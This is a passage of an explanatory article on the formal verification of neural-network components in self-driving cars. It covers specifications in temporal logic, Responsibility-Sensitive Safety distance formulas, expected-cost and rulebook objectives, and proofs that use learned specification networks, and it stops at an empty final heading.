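# Formal verification of machine-learned components in autonomous driving

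## Learned components in a self-driving car, and what a proof about them says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually by computer, to show that a system meets a precise requirement in every situation of a specified kind. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and critical software. A self-driving car is harder to verify because much of its software is trained rather than written line by line. Neural networks do most of the recognising of what is on the road, and in some cars they also choose the steering and braking. A neural network is a large mathematical function containing numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Proving anything about such a car requires stating what it should do, describing the roads it will meet, and reasoning about functions with millions of these numbers.

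### The parts of a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, which is a pipeline. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning supply raw data, and localisation matches the data to a map to locate the car. Perception identifies objects in the data and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates the paths of those objects over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory for the car, and control converts it into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Work on verification often groups planning and control as the controller, which turns the perceived scene into steering, braking and acceleration.

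Perception is nearly always learned, because nobody has managed to write down in code what a pedestrian looks like at dusk, in rain, half hidden by a van. Prediction is usually learned too. Whether planning is learned varies by company, and low-level control is the part engineers most often still write by hand, as equations.

The alternative is to train one network for the whole task, called an end-to-end system. It takes in camera images, sometimes along with radar, a map and the desired route, and outputs steering angles and accelerations. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so an error in the final command leads to corrections even in the earliest stages of image processing. Tesla switched to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network in that version replaced thousands of lines of hand-written C++.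 Developers commonly train these networks to copy human drivers, then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward, to improve how they handle rare and dangerous situations.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), however, calls the term "end-to-end" "increasingly overloaded", because many systems described this way keep recognisable internal stages and train them together around the final driving behaviour. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has a mixed design. According to its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the components exchange learned numerical codes as well as explicit objects and pieces of road map. Explicit objects help with proof because an engineer can state a requirement about them, such as "every vehicle within 60 metres appears in this list". A system that maps pixels straight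 to a steering angle has no such list to check. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that modular systems also make it much easier to trace a failure to one component.

A company can add a checker to either design, a component that accepts or rejects what the controller proposes. The checker may be a few hand-written rules (such as rejecting any trajectory that mounts the kerb) or another network, which would then need a proof of its own. Waymo (2026) describes a separate AI-based safety system that monitors every trajectory its driving software proposes. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument.

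Every number in a neural network can be inspected, although people often call the network a black box. A typical unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's come from the previous layer and training has fixed the weights w and the offset b. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that is small by present standards, has some 60 million of these weights and offsets. They define the function exactly, but no line of it corresponds to "if there is a person ahead, brake", and a reviewer who reads them learns nothing about what the car will do at a zebra crossing. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) points out that in most traditional applications of verification, the system is a C program or a circuit description, which a person wrote for reasons that a proof can use. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026)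 describes the choice between rule-based and learned parts as a compromise, since rule-based parts are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned parts tend to scale better. A proof also concerns one particular set of weights, so a company that updates its network from fleet data has to prove the property again for each release.

### System, environment model, specification

Seshia and colleagues set out verification as a question with three inputs. S is a model of the system, E is a model of its environment, and Φ (phi) is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. The question is whether S, running in E, always satisfies Φ, which logicians write as

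S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

A verifier that reaches an answer returns either a proof that Φ holds or a counterexample, which is a concrete run in which Φ fails. For example, a counterexample might give a specific speed and camera image for which the car hits the van ahead. Engineers can replay the run and fix what caused the failure.

A proof about a car depends on a model of its environment, which is easy to overlook. The model includes assumptions about friction, how hard other vehicles can brake, and where they can suddenly appear. In older applications of verification, it does little harm if the model allows behavior that never occurs in reality. For driving, it can make verification useless. If the model lets an oncoming lorry swerve at any instant, every controller fails, and the verifier reports many crashes that no driver could have avoided. Seshia and colleagues warn about these spurious reports.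 A model that excludes behavior found on real roads is worse, because the proof then succeeds but doesn't apply to those roads.

The same scheme fits a network on its own, with a set of inputs in the place of the environment. In the field's annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) document in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. For a network f, a set D of inputs and a set P of acceptable outputs, the property is

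for every x in D, f(x) lies in P

The contest states each task as a description of a counterexample to the property, which is an x in D for which f(x) falls outside P. The property holds if the verifier shows that no such x exists, and is false if the verifier finds one. A verifier may also run out of time or precision and return "unknown", which leaves open whether the property holds.

### The emergency braking example

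Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, worked with an automatic emergency brake. A car approaches a stationary vehicle, with a starting speed of up to 40 mph and a starting distance of up to 60 metres. Radar measures the gap within 30 metres. Beyond that the system depends on a camera and an image network that reports whether a vehicle is ahead. A controller takes in the speed, the distance and the network's report, and moves between modes that run from no action through a warning to full braking. The requirement is a safe distance, for instance

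Φ = G[0,T] (dist(t) ≥ 5 m)

where G[0,T] means "at every moment from 0 to T". The notation is signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Nothing in Φ mentions pictures or networks. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifications of this kind for exactly that reason: nobody has to define "vehicle" in terms of pixels.

"The network classifies correctly" and "the car does not hit anything" are different requirements, and a braking example shows how much they can differ. The example uses illustrative braking figures and assumes that the controller brakes fully as soon as either sensor reports the obstacle, with no reaction time. A car at speed v that slows at a steady rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), that is 20 metres on a dry road, with a = 8 m/s², and 40 metres on a wet one, with a = 4 m/s².

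If the obstacle is 50 metres ahead on the dry road and the network misses it in every picture, the radar still detects it at 30 metres. The car stops in 20 metres, with 10 to spare, so Φ holds despite the network's error. On the wet road, the car has the same 30 metres but needs 40 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 20 mph. A collision can also happen on the dry road with a perfect network. If the obstacle is round a bend and comes into view only at 15 metres, the car hits it at about 20 mph even though no component made a perception error.

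Dreossi and colleagues base a method on this gap. They analyse the car twice without the real network, once assuming that every classification is right and once assuming that every classification is wrong. The network matters only for starting conditions that are safe under the first assumption and unsafe under the second. In the arithmetic above, at 40 mph on the wet road, those are the cases where the obstacle comes into view at 45 metres or more; on the dry road there are none. They call a misclassification "benign" if it leads to no violation. A high accuracy score therefore establishes little about the car's safety by itself, because a network that errs on one picture in a hundred may make only benign errors, or may make all its errors on wet roads at long range.

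Single pictures also leave out the closed loop between a car and its surroundings, in which each action changes what the sensors pick up next. Braking changes the distance at which the next picture shows an obstacle, and a network that missed the obstacle in one frame has another chance to detect it a fraction of a second later. Errors can also compound. If a lane-keeping network places the centre of the lane slightly too far left, it steers the car to the left, where the camera's view is less like the training pictures and the network may err more.

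### Proofs, tests and the limits of each

A proof about a system covers every input in a set, including those nobody thought to test. The stopping formula, v²/(2a), is a very simple example. It grows with v and shrinks as a grows, so its largest value over all speeds up to 40 mph and all decelerations of at least 4 m/s² is 40 metres, reached at 40 mph and 4 m/s². This single calculation covers every combination in those ranges. Testing the brakes at 10, 20, 30 and 40 mph gives four measurements and a reasonable belief that nothing odd happens at the speeds in between.

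That belief is not reasonable for neural networks. Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can change the output, and testing every image is impossible. Dreossi and colleagues count 256^(1000×600×3) possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number more than four million digits long. They instead use falsification, a directed search for a situation that violates the specification. This can find a crash, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets the specification.

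Regulators still rely on tests. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to demonstrate sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Road tests have the advantage of exercising the actual car, whereas a proof concerns a model of it. However, serious crashes are so rare that measuring their frequency by driving alone would take a vast number of kilometres.

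The reliability of a "proved" result depends on whether the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. Suppose a verifier certifies that the camera network reports an obstacle in every picture in a set showing a stationary car at 50 metres in varying light. If the verifier is sound, the network does report an obstacle in every one. An unsound verifier might skip pictures at a particular level of dusk light in which the network misses the car, and the engineers would then release the self-driving car based on a false certificate.

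A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but not complete. They compute a range that is certain to contain the network's outputs but is wider than necessary, which can produce the "don't know" state described in *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions. For example, the braking network may detect the car in all of those dusk pictures, while the verifier's cautious estimate of the lowest detection score falls below the threshold. The engineers then have neither a certificate nor a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verifiers for safety. A lack of soundness is plainly more dangerous than a lack of completeness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since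 a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

Any proof about a car also holds only under its assumptions. In driving, the outer limit of those assumptions is usually called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists geography and time of day among the possible restrictions. Another vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature for access-controlled motorways only, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The 40-metre bound assumed a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². On ice, at 1 m/s², the car needs 160 metres, so the proof is still correct but does not apply. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli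 and Seshia, 2021) therefore calls for a monitor that detects when the car is about to leave its domain, and a safe fallback, such as a call to a human supervisor or a manoeuvre that protects the people in and around the car even if it ends the trip.

### Specifications that people write only in part

Minimum distance is a convenient requirement because people can write down all of it. Much of what they want from a driver can't be written down so completely. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, said the trouble with the company's older modular approach was that "codifying human values was really difficult" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Data may supply what people cannot write down, and it can enter at several points.

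A learned component can define a concept used in a specification. In "whenever a stop sign is visible, the car brakes", the logic is hand-written, but no formula defines "a stop sign is visible". *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network, called a specification network, to define it.

Another learned component is the cost function, which assigns higher numbers to worse trips. Engineers may specify that a collision counts for more than a minute's delay and leave the exact weights to be learned from data. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by estimating the reward that best explains the recorded choices of human drivers. Seshia and colleagues caution that the estimate depends on the amount and quality of the data and on the features hand-picked by the designer. If the features don't include the distance to a cyclist, the learned cost can't take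 that distance into account, however much driving data is used.

The environment model can also be learned. It belongs to E, not Φ, but it affects the meaning of a guarantee just as much. Waymo (2026) announced its World Model, a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar images for simulated driving, and other researchers fit models of how human drivers behave. A property that holds in a learned traffic model holds on the street only to the extent that the model matches real traffic.

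The smallest learned component is a single number fitted to data. An engineer might write the template dist(t) ≥ τ·v(t), which requires a following gap of τ seconds, and then choose τ so that 99 per cent of a sample of careful drivers satisfy it. This is an example of specification mining, which means inferring a specification from observed behaviour. Seshia and colleagues discuss the technique and suggest that a "likely" specification could be good enough for testing a learned component. Fitting τ to data makes the proof no harder than choosing it by hand would. But whether τ is suitable depends on the drivers in the sample, and a sample from a dry summer would probably give a gap too short for wet roads in November.

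## Stating the objective: traffic rules and the expected cost of accidents and delay

The two main ways to specify good driving are a set of rules that the car must never break, such as keeping a safe distance, and an expected cost that it should keep low. The expected cost is a single number that averages the harm and delay over everything that may happen on a trip. Proving that a car follows rules is usually easier than proving that it keeps the cost low, but a cost makes it possible to weigh one harm against another.

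### A traffic rule in temporal logic

UN Regulation 157, on the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires an active system to follow the traffic rules of the country it is driving in, as the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) point out. Lawyers write those rules for people, so engineers have to translate them before a computer can check whether the system follows them.

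They usually translate into a temporal logic, such as the signal temporal logic of the emergency braking example. A simpler one, linear temporal logic, treats time as a series of steps and adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- G p: p is true at every step from now on
- F p: p is true now or at some later step
- X p: p is true at the next step
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true

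*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses this logic to express German traffic rules for dual carriageways. Each rule has the form G(premise → conclusion), with exceptions included in the premise.

Take the rule that drivers may only overtake on the left. The statute does not define overtaking, but German courts have held that passing a vehicle is enough, even if the driver never returns to the original lane. Passing car j on the right therefore means that car i is behind j, then to its right, then in front of it:

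behind ∧ X(behind U (right U in-front))

The law allows this in some places. Cars may pass on the right in a lane that diverges from the main carriageway, in an acceleration lane, in dense traffic, and in built-up areas except on motorways. With those exceptions, the whole rule is

G( ¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway) → ¬(behind ∧ X(behind U (right U in-front))) )

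A program can check any recorded or planned drive against this formula once someone has defined its terms. "Dense" has no numerical definition in law, so Esterle and colleagues defined it as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres. Another rule requires an overtaking car to be "substantially" faster, and for this they used 10 km/h, a figure from a court ruling about lorries. They also found that two rules in the code conflict where a lane ends, because traffic on the main carriageway has right of way but drivers must let others merge in turn. The statute doesn't specify which rule takes precedence.

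Esterle and colleagues checked recorded traffic against their formulas and found that human drivers broke them fairly often. Drivers followed the car in front more closely than the safe-distance rule allowed about 8 per cent of the time in the German recording and about 4 per cent in the Chinese one. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. These figures depend on how the rules are defined as well as on the drivers. For example, adding a one-second reaction time to the safe distance produced many more violations than an earlier study had found. A car that obeyed every formula would drive differently from the people around it, which can itself be hazardous.

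Linear temporal logic gives only a yes or no on whether a drive obeyed a rule, while signal temporal logic also gives a margin, called robustness. For the rule "the distance is always at least 5 metres", the standard robustness is the smallest distance during the drive minus 5. A drive with a smallest distance of 7 metres scores +2, and one with a smallest distance of 3 metres scores −2. Planning software can use this score to choose a slight violation over a serious one.

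Nobody has yet formalised a whole traffic code. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe formal versions of motorway, intersection and traffic-light rules, and report that researchers often start with a subset because encoding a full code is laborious. New frameworks for writing and checking such rules continue to appear, including *MakSafe* (2026).

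### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

German law requires a driver to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the car in front brakes suddenly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines that distance in a way that has become a standard reference. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), was developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care" in civil law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give rather than something to take, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

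For the first rule, suppose a rear car at speed v_r follows a front car at speed v_f. In the model's worst case, the front car brakes at a_max,brake. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_accel during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at a_min,brake or harder until it stops.

During the reaction time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a_accel. By the stopping formula, v²/(2a), the minimum safe distance is

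d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·a_min,brake) − v_f²/(2·a_max,brake)

or zero if this comes out negative. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the model assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is required to. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

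Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of at least 4 and at most 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes, by which time it is doing 22 m/s. It needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is

21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

which is about 2.8 seconds of driving.

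A safe gap can later become too small, so RSS also specifies how the rear car must respond. It may accelerate at up to a_accel for ρ seconds, and must then brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front. The drive starts in a safe situation. Whenever the situation becomes unsafe, the gap at that moment is still just large enough for the required response to prevent a collision, and the response ends either in a safe situation or at a standstill. The same argument then applies to the next stretch of driving.

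The model treats sideways movement similarly, and counts a situation as dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. A car can work out its required response to each neighbour separately, then obey the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed the lengthwise part with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions with continuous motion.

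The 56.5-metre gap depends heavily on the chosen limits. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and the rear car needs a gap of 61.5 metres. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, and the required gap is close to 81.5 metres. Engineers could always assume this worst case by setting a_max,brake to infinity, but the car would then treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that setting because traffic could not flow normally.

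### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proves

The theorem has two forms. In the first, a car that follows RSS will not hit the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than a_max,brake and never reverses. In the second, there are no collisions if every road user follows RSS. *Vision Zero* (2019) later extended RSS to driver assistance, and its guarantees also require all agents to comply.

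People who cite the result sometimes drop these conditions, which has led to a dispute about what it shows. In one public exchange, an advocate of provable safety wrote that if all cars abide by the rules, they will only *have* accidents when their sensors are wrong. A critic objected that pedestrians also use the road and do not follow RSS, so the proof cannot rule out hitting one. The critic also said that a road may be more slippery than the car's software estimates, and that the software may misread the road's layout even when every sensor works. The advocate answered that the result was about responsibility and changed "have" to "cause". He also added exceptions, including one for pedestrians who jump into the road away from a crossing.

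In the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, and a car there must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from a person who is standing still. The radius assumes that the person needs half a second to react and can accelerate and brake at up to 2 m/s². When a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light, however, the car may drive past at normal speed on the assumption that he will stay on the pavement. If he steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under the model.

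The objection to "have" is therefore correct, since a car can follow RSS perfectly and still kill someone. "Cause" is defensible, but partly because the model defines who is to blame. A manufacturer could weaken the guarantee by assuming that pedestrians are more careful than they are, and every step of the proof would still hold. Both sides accepted that the guarantee depends on such assumptions, but they disagreed about whether a proof based on them is very informative about real streets. That depends on measurements of how people behave, which the proof can't supply.

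### The parked car and the expected cost

A car that stays parked satisfies the rule that it must never drive into anything, and a verifier would correctly report the property as proved. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar point about busy motorways, where demanding absolute safety "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

One remedy is to add a rule that the car must reach its destination. The formula F(arrived) requires the car to arrive eventually, but sets no limit on how long the trip takes. A deadline would set that limit, but the car may be unable to meet it safely if the road is blocked. German law has a vaguer rule, which forbids driving so slowly without good reason that it impedes the flow of traffic. Making this rule precise is difficult because it requires defining a good reason and deciding how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

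An expected cost answers that question with a number. A policy is a way of choosing actions in every situation the car may meet. For a given policy,

J = E[accident cost + delay cost]

where E means the average over everything that may happen, such as traffic, weather and sensor errors. The accident cost is the number of accidents times the cost of one, and the delay cost is the minutes lost times the cost of a minute.

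In an invented example, an accident costs 2,000,000 and a minute of delay costs 0.40, in any currency. Under policy A, the car drives briskly, has 1 accident per 10 million kilometres and loses 0.1 minutes per kilometre. Under policy B, it drives more cautiously and has half as many accidents, but loses 0.6 minutes per kilometre. The table shows the costs per kilometre at this accident cost and at three times that cost.

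| Policy | Cost of one accident | Accident cost | Delay cost | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| B | 2,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| A | 6,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| B | 6,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

Policy A is better when an accident is priced at 2,000,000, and policy B is better at 6,000,000, though neither car has changed. The order reverses at 4,000,000, where one accident costs as much as 10 million minutes, or about 19 years, of delay. Only the ratio of the two prices affects the choice, since doubling both prices doubles every total and leaves the order the same.

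The parked car has a high J because its delay cost keeps growing while the passenger waits. But a low J doesn't rule out any particular act. If running a red light on an empty road at night saves time and adds almost no risk, a policy that minimises J will run it, unless J includes a cost for breaking the law.

The result also depends on accurate accident rates. If policy A's true rate were 1.5 accidents per 10 million kilometres, its cost at the lower price would be 0.34, the same as B's. Some statistical methods can bound an expected cost from measured error rates, but accident rates this low are hard to measure.

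Wongpiromsarn (2026) points out in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that an average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 on every trip, while another has a cost of 1,000 on one trip in 1,000 and zero on the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1. Conditional value at risk distinguishes them by averaging only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1 per cent of trips, the first policy has an average cost of 1 and the second has an average cost of 100. Whether the second policy is worse is a judgement about risk on which people can reasonably disagree.

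### Ranked rules

A rulebook, which is a set of rules in order of priority, falls between absolute rules and a single cost. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. The design of this function matters when the car has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule gives 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, then 50 km/h and 90 km/h score the same when the car must briefly exceed the limit. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time above the limit by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

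One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. For example, if "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross a double line", a car that cannot stop in time will swerve into an empty opposite lane. The ranking may leave some pairs of rules unordered, so the car's maker can choose between them.

Treating collisions that are the car's fault as worse than others can lead a planner to choose a harder impact to avoid blame. Censi and colleagues tested their planner with two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions ranked equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to slow down. It hit the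 other vehicle, which was coming the wrong way in its own lane, when at-fault collisions ranked as worse, and the impact was harder.

A strict ranking also sets no limit on how badly the car may violate a lower rule to do slightly better on a higher one. If accidents always rank above delay, policy B beats policy A however much delay it adds, and a third policy with slightly fewer accidents and an hour's delay per kilometre beats both. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give an example in which violations of 3.005 and 100 on two ranked rules count as better than 3.006 and 2, although the difference on the first rule is negligible. They also note that strict rankings of continuous quantities generally can't be expressed as a single objective function, which most optimisation software requires.

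Their solution is to sort violations into a few bands, so that small differences no longer count. They apply it to a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle, with the rules ranked as no collision, then progress, then staying in lane. The best path scores 0, 1 and 1 because it avoids a collision, makes good progress and leaves the lane briefly. A path that stays in the lane but makes little progress scores 0, 5 and 0, and ranks lower because its score on the second rule is worse. With only a few bands per rule, software can combine the scores into one number, like digits, and minimise it.

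Thresholds are another solution. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), each rule has its own measure of risk, such as the expected cost or the conditional value at risk, and an acceptable level. Only the excess over that level counts, so lower-ranked rules determine the choice between options that are all safe enough. If the acceptable level is 2 accidents per 10 million kilometres, policies A and B both meet it, and A is chosen because it causes less delay. If the level is 0.7, only B meets it, so B is chosen. The threshold has a similar role to the accident price in J, but the public can probably understand and debate a limit on accidents more easily than a price.

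A weighted cost is a special case of a rulebook in which all the rules have equal rank and the designer combines them in a weighted sum. A rulebook can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and comfort, and lets the order of the groups depend on the driving context, such as whether an emergency vehicle is present.

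### Who sets the weights

Traffic law settles part of the ranking, mainly by listing exceptions to its rules. It doesn't set how many minutes of delay are worth one accident, and it can be a poor guide where most drivers ignore it. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Either keeping to the limit or keeping up with traffic can make an accident more likely, so ranking legal speed first is not always safest.

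Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits in RSS, such as the hardest braking a car must expect, because those numbers determine what every driver may assume about the others. They accept that the values may differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads. Censi and colleagues similarly argue that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that affect safety and liability, after public debate. Both groups worked for companies that would benefit from an agreed standard, because a maker that has met one is in a better position after a crash. Their argument may still be right, but the public has reason to look closely at how a standard assigns fault.

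Makers would then settle the rest. In 2019 the nuTonomy rulebook had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules as minor as "do not scare farm animals". In their scheme, people write the highest-priority safety rules by hand, and the company can learn some of the lower-priority ones from observed driving. Makers also choose between policies like A and B whenever they tune how cautious a car is. A company that releases A when it could have released B has implicitly valued an accident at less than 10 million minutes of its passengers' time.

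## Specifications that are themselves partly learned

The rules and costs in a specification can contain learned parts, such as a network that detects stop signs or a cost function fitted to driving data. A verifier can still work with them, but its proof then covers the network's detections or the fitted cost, not real stop signs or real harm. Connecting the two requires measuring how often, and where, the learned part is wrong.

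### Why the stop-sign rule has no formula

A camera image is a grid of numbers, and a formula over those numbers for "this image contains a stop sign" would have to be true of images of stop signs at every distance and angle, in shade or half hidden by a branch, and false of an image of a red octagonal advertisement. Xie, Kersting and Neider point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone with such a formula could use it as the detector and would not need machine learning.

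*Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) writes rules of this kind in two ways. Some refer to the world itself. One requires that for every pedestrian within a given range, the detector report a pedestrian at almost the same position. Engineers can check this on recordings in which people have labelled the pedestrians, but a verifier can't evaluate it on unlabelled images. Other rules refer to the detector's output. One requires a car to have stopped within 0.3 seconds after its detector identifies a stop sign with a probability of at least 0.9. A program can evaluate this at any moment, but a car also satisfies the rule if its detector misses every stop sign.

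Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the behaviour of the whole car. This works well for collisions, because distance can be measured without recognising anything. It works less well for the duty to stop at a sign, because checking that duty requires recognising the sign. A map of surveyed signs would cover most of them, but not those put up after the survey.

### A network inside the specification

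Xie and colleagues consider a network f that takes in the front camera's image and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". They propose training a specification network g for the single task of recognising stop signs, with the output "yes" or "no". The rule becomes

for every image x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Their assertion language generalises this. An assertion has a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition that the inputs and outputs must then meet. The list can include several specification networks.

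To check the rule, their software turns both networks into one set of constraints. Each unit gets a variable for its weighted sum, z, and another for its output, y, with the constraint that y = 0 if z ≤ 0 and y = z if z > 0. The constraints for all the units together describe exactly what f and g compute, and the same pixel variables feed both. The software then adds the opposite of the rule:

g(x) = yes and f(x) ≠ decelerate

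A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints at once, and the rule holds for every image if no such values exist. (In the paper's main theorem, as printed, the rule holds if the negated condition is satisfiable, which should read "unsatisfiable".) Xie and colleagues built this on Marabou, an existing solver, mainly by extending its input language and tracking which variables belonged to which network.

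Suppose an image has a single pixel x between 0 and 1. Let g output "yes" when max(0, x − 0.6) is positive, and let f decelerate when max(0, x − 0.5) is positive. A counterexample to the rule that f decelerates whenever g outputs "yes" would need x > 0.6 and x ≤ 0.5, which is impossible, so the rule holds. If the offset in f were 0.7, x = 0.65 would be a counterexample.

A rule about every image also covers grids of random numbers, which no camera will ever produce. Xie and colleagues exclude them with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. It tends to reproduce an image badly if the image is unlike its training data. For an autoencoder a, a distance d and a tolerance ε, the restricted rule is

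for every image x: if d(x, a(x)) ≤ ε, then the original property holds

In their tests on handwritten digits, counterexamples found without this condition were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The examples shown with the condition are much more recognisable. However, the autoencoder may also badly reproduce an unusual but real scene, such as a sign half covered in snow. The proof then leaves that scene out, although f is quite likely to fail on it.

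### The experiments, and proofs that may be vacuous

Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on two public image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of German traffic signs. They used ten classes from each and repeated everything five times with different networks. They limited each task to 30 minutes.

| Property | Tasks per collection | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
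| If g detects class c, f outputs c | 50 | Counterexamples, one timeout | All proved |
| If the autoencoder accepts the image and f outputs c, f is confident | 1,000 | All counterexamples | All counterexamples |
| f and a second network give nearly equal outputs | 50 | All counterexamples | All counterexamples |

The networks were tiny. For the class property on traffic signs, the images had 256 pixels, f had three hidden layers of 12 units, and g had three of 5. That gives f fewer than 4,000 weights, compared with about 60 million in AlexNet. None of the networks controlled a vehicle, since f only identified the sign. The large number of counterexamples isn't surprising, because Xie and colleagues didn't train the networks to satisfy the properties.

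The 50 proofs are more surprising. The class property had no autoencoder to exclude noise, so it covered every possible input. Two separately trained networks had to agree on every pattern of pixels for which g reported the sign, and they did for all ten signs in all five repetitions. Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution of the images explains this agreement.

Another possible explanation is that g never outputs "yes". In the one-pixel example, changing the offset in g from 0.6 to 1.1 has that effect, since x can't exceed 1. The rule "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate" is then true of every f, including one that never decelerates. Logicians call a proof of such a rule vacuous. A small recogniser could easily learn to output "no" every time, because most of its training images don't show what it is meant to recognise. With ten equally common classes, it would be right 90 per cent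 of the time. The paper reports neither the accuracy of g nor any check that g can output "yes", so the proofs may be vacuous.

An engineer can easily check this by using the solver to find out whether any input makes g output "yes", or by running g on photographs of stop signs. The solver can rule out only a g that never outputs "yes", so a g that responds to just one odd pattern of noise would pass. The share of real signs that g detects is more informative, and it also determines how useful a proof is on the road.

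### From the proof to real stop signs

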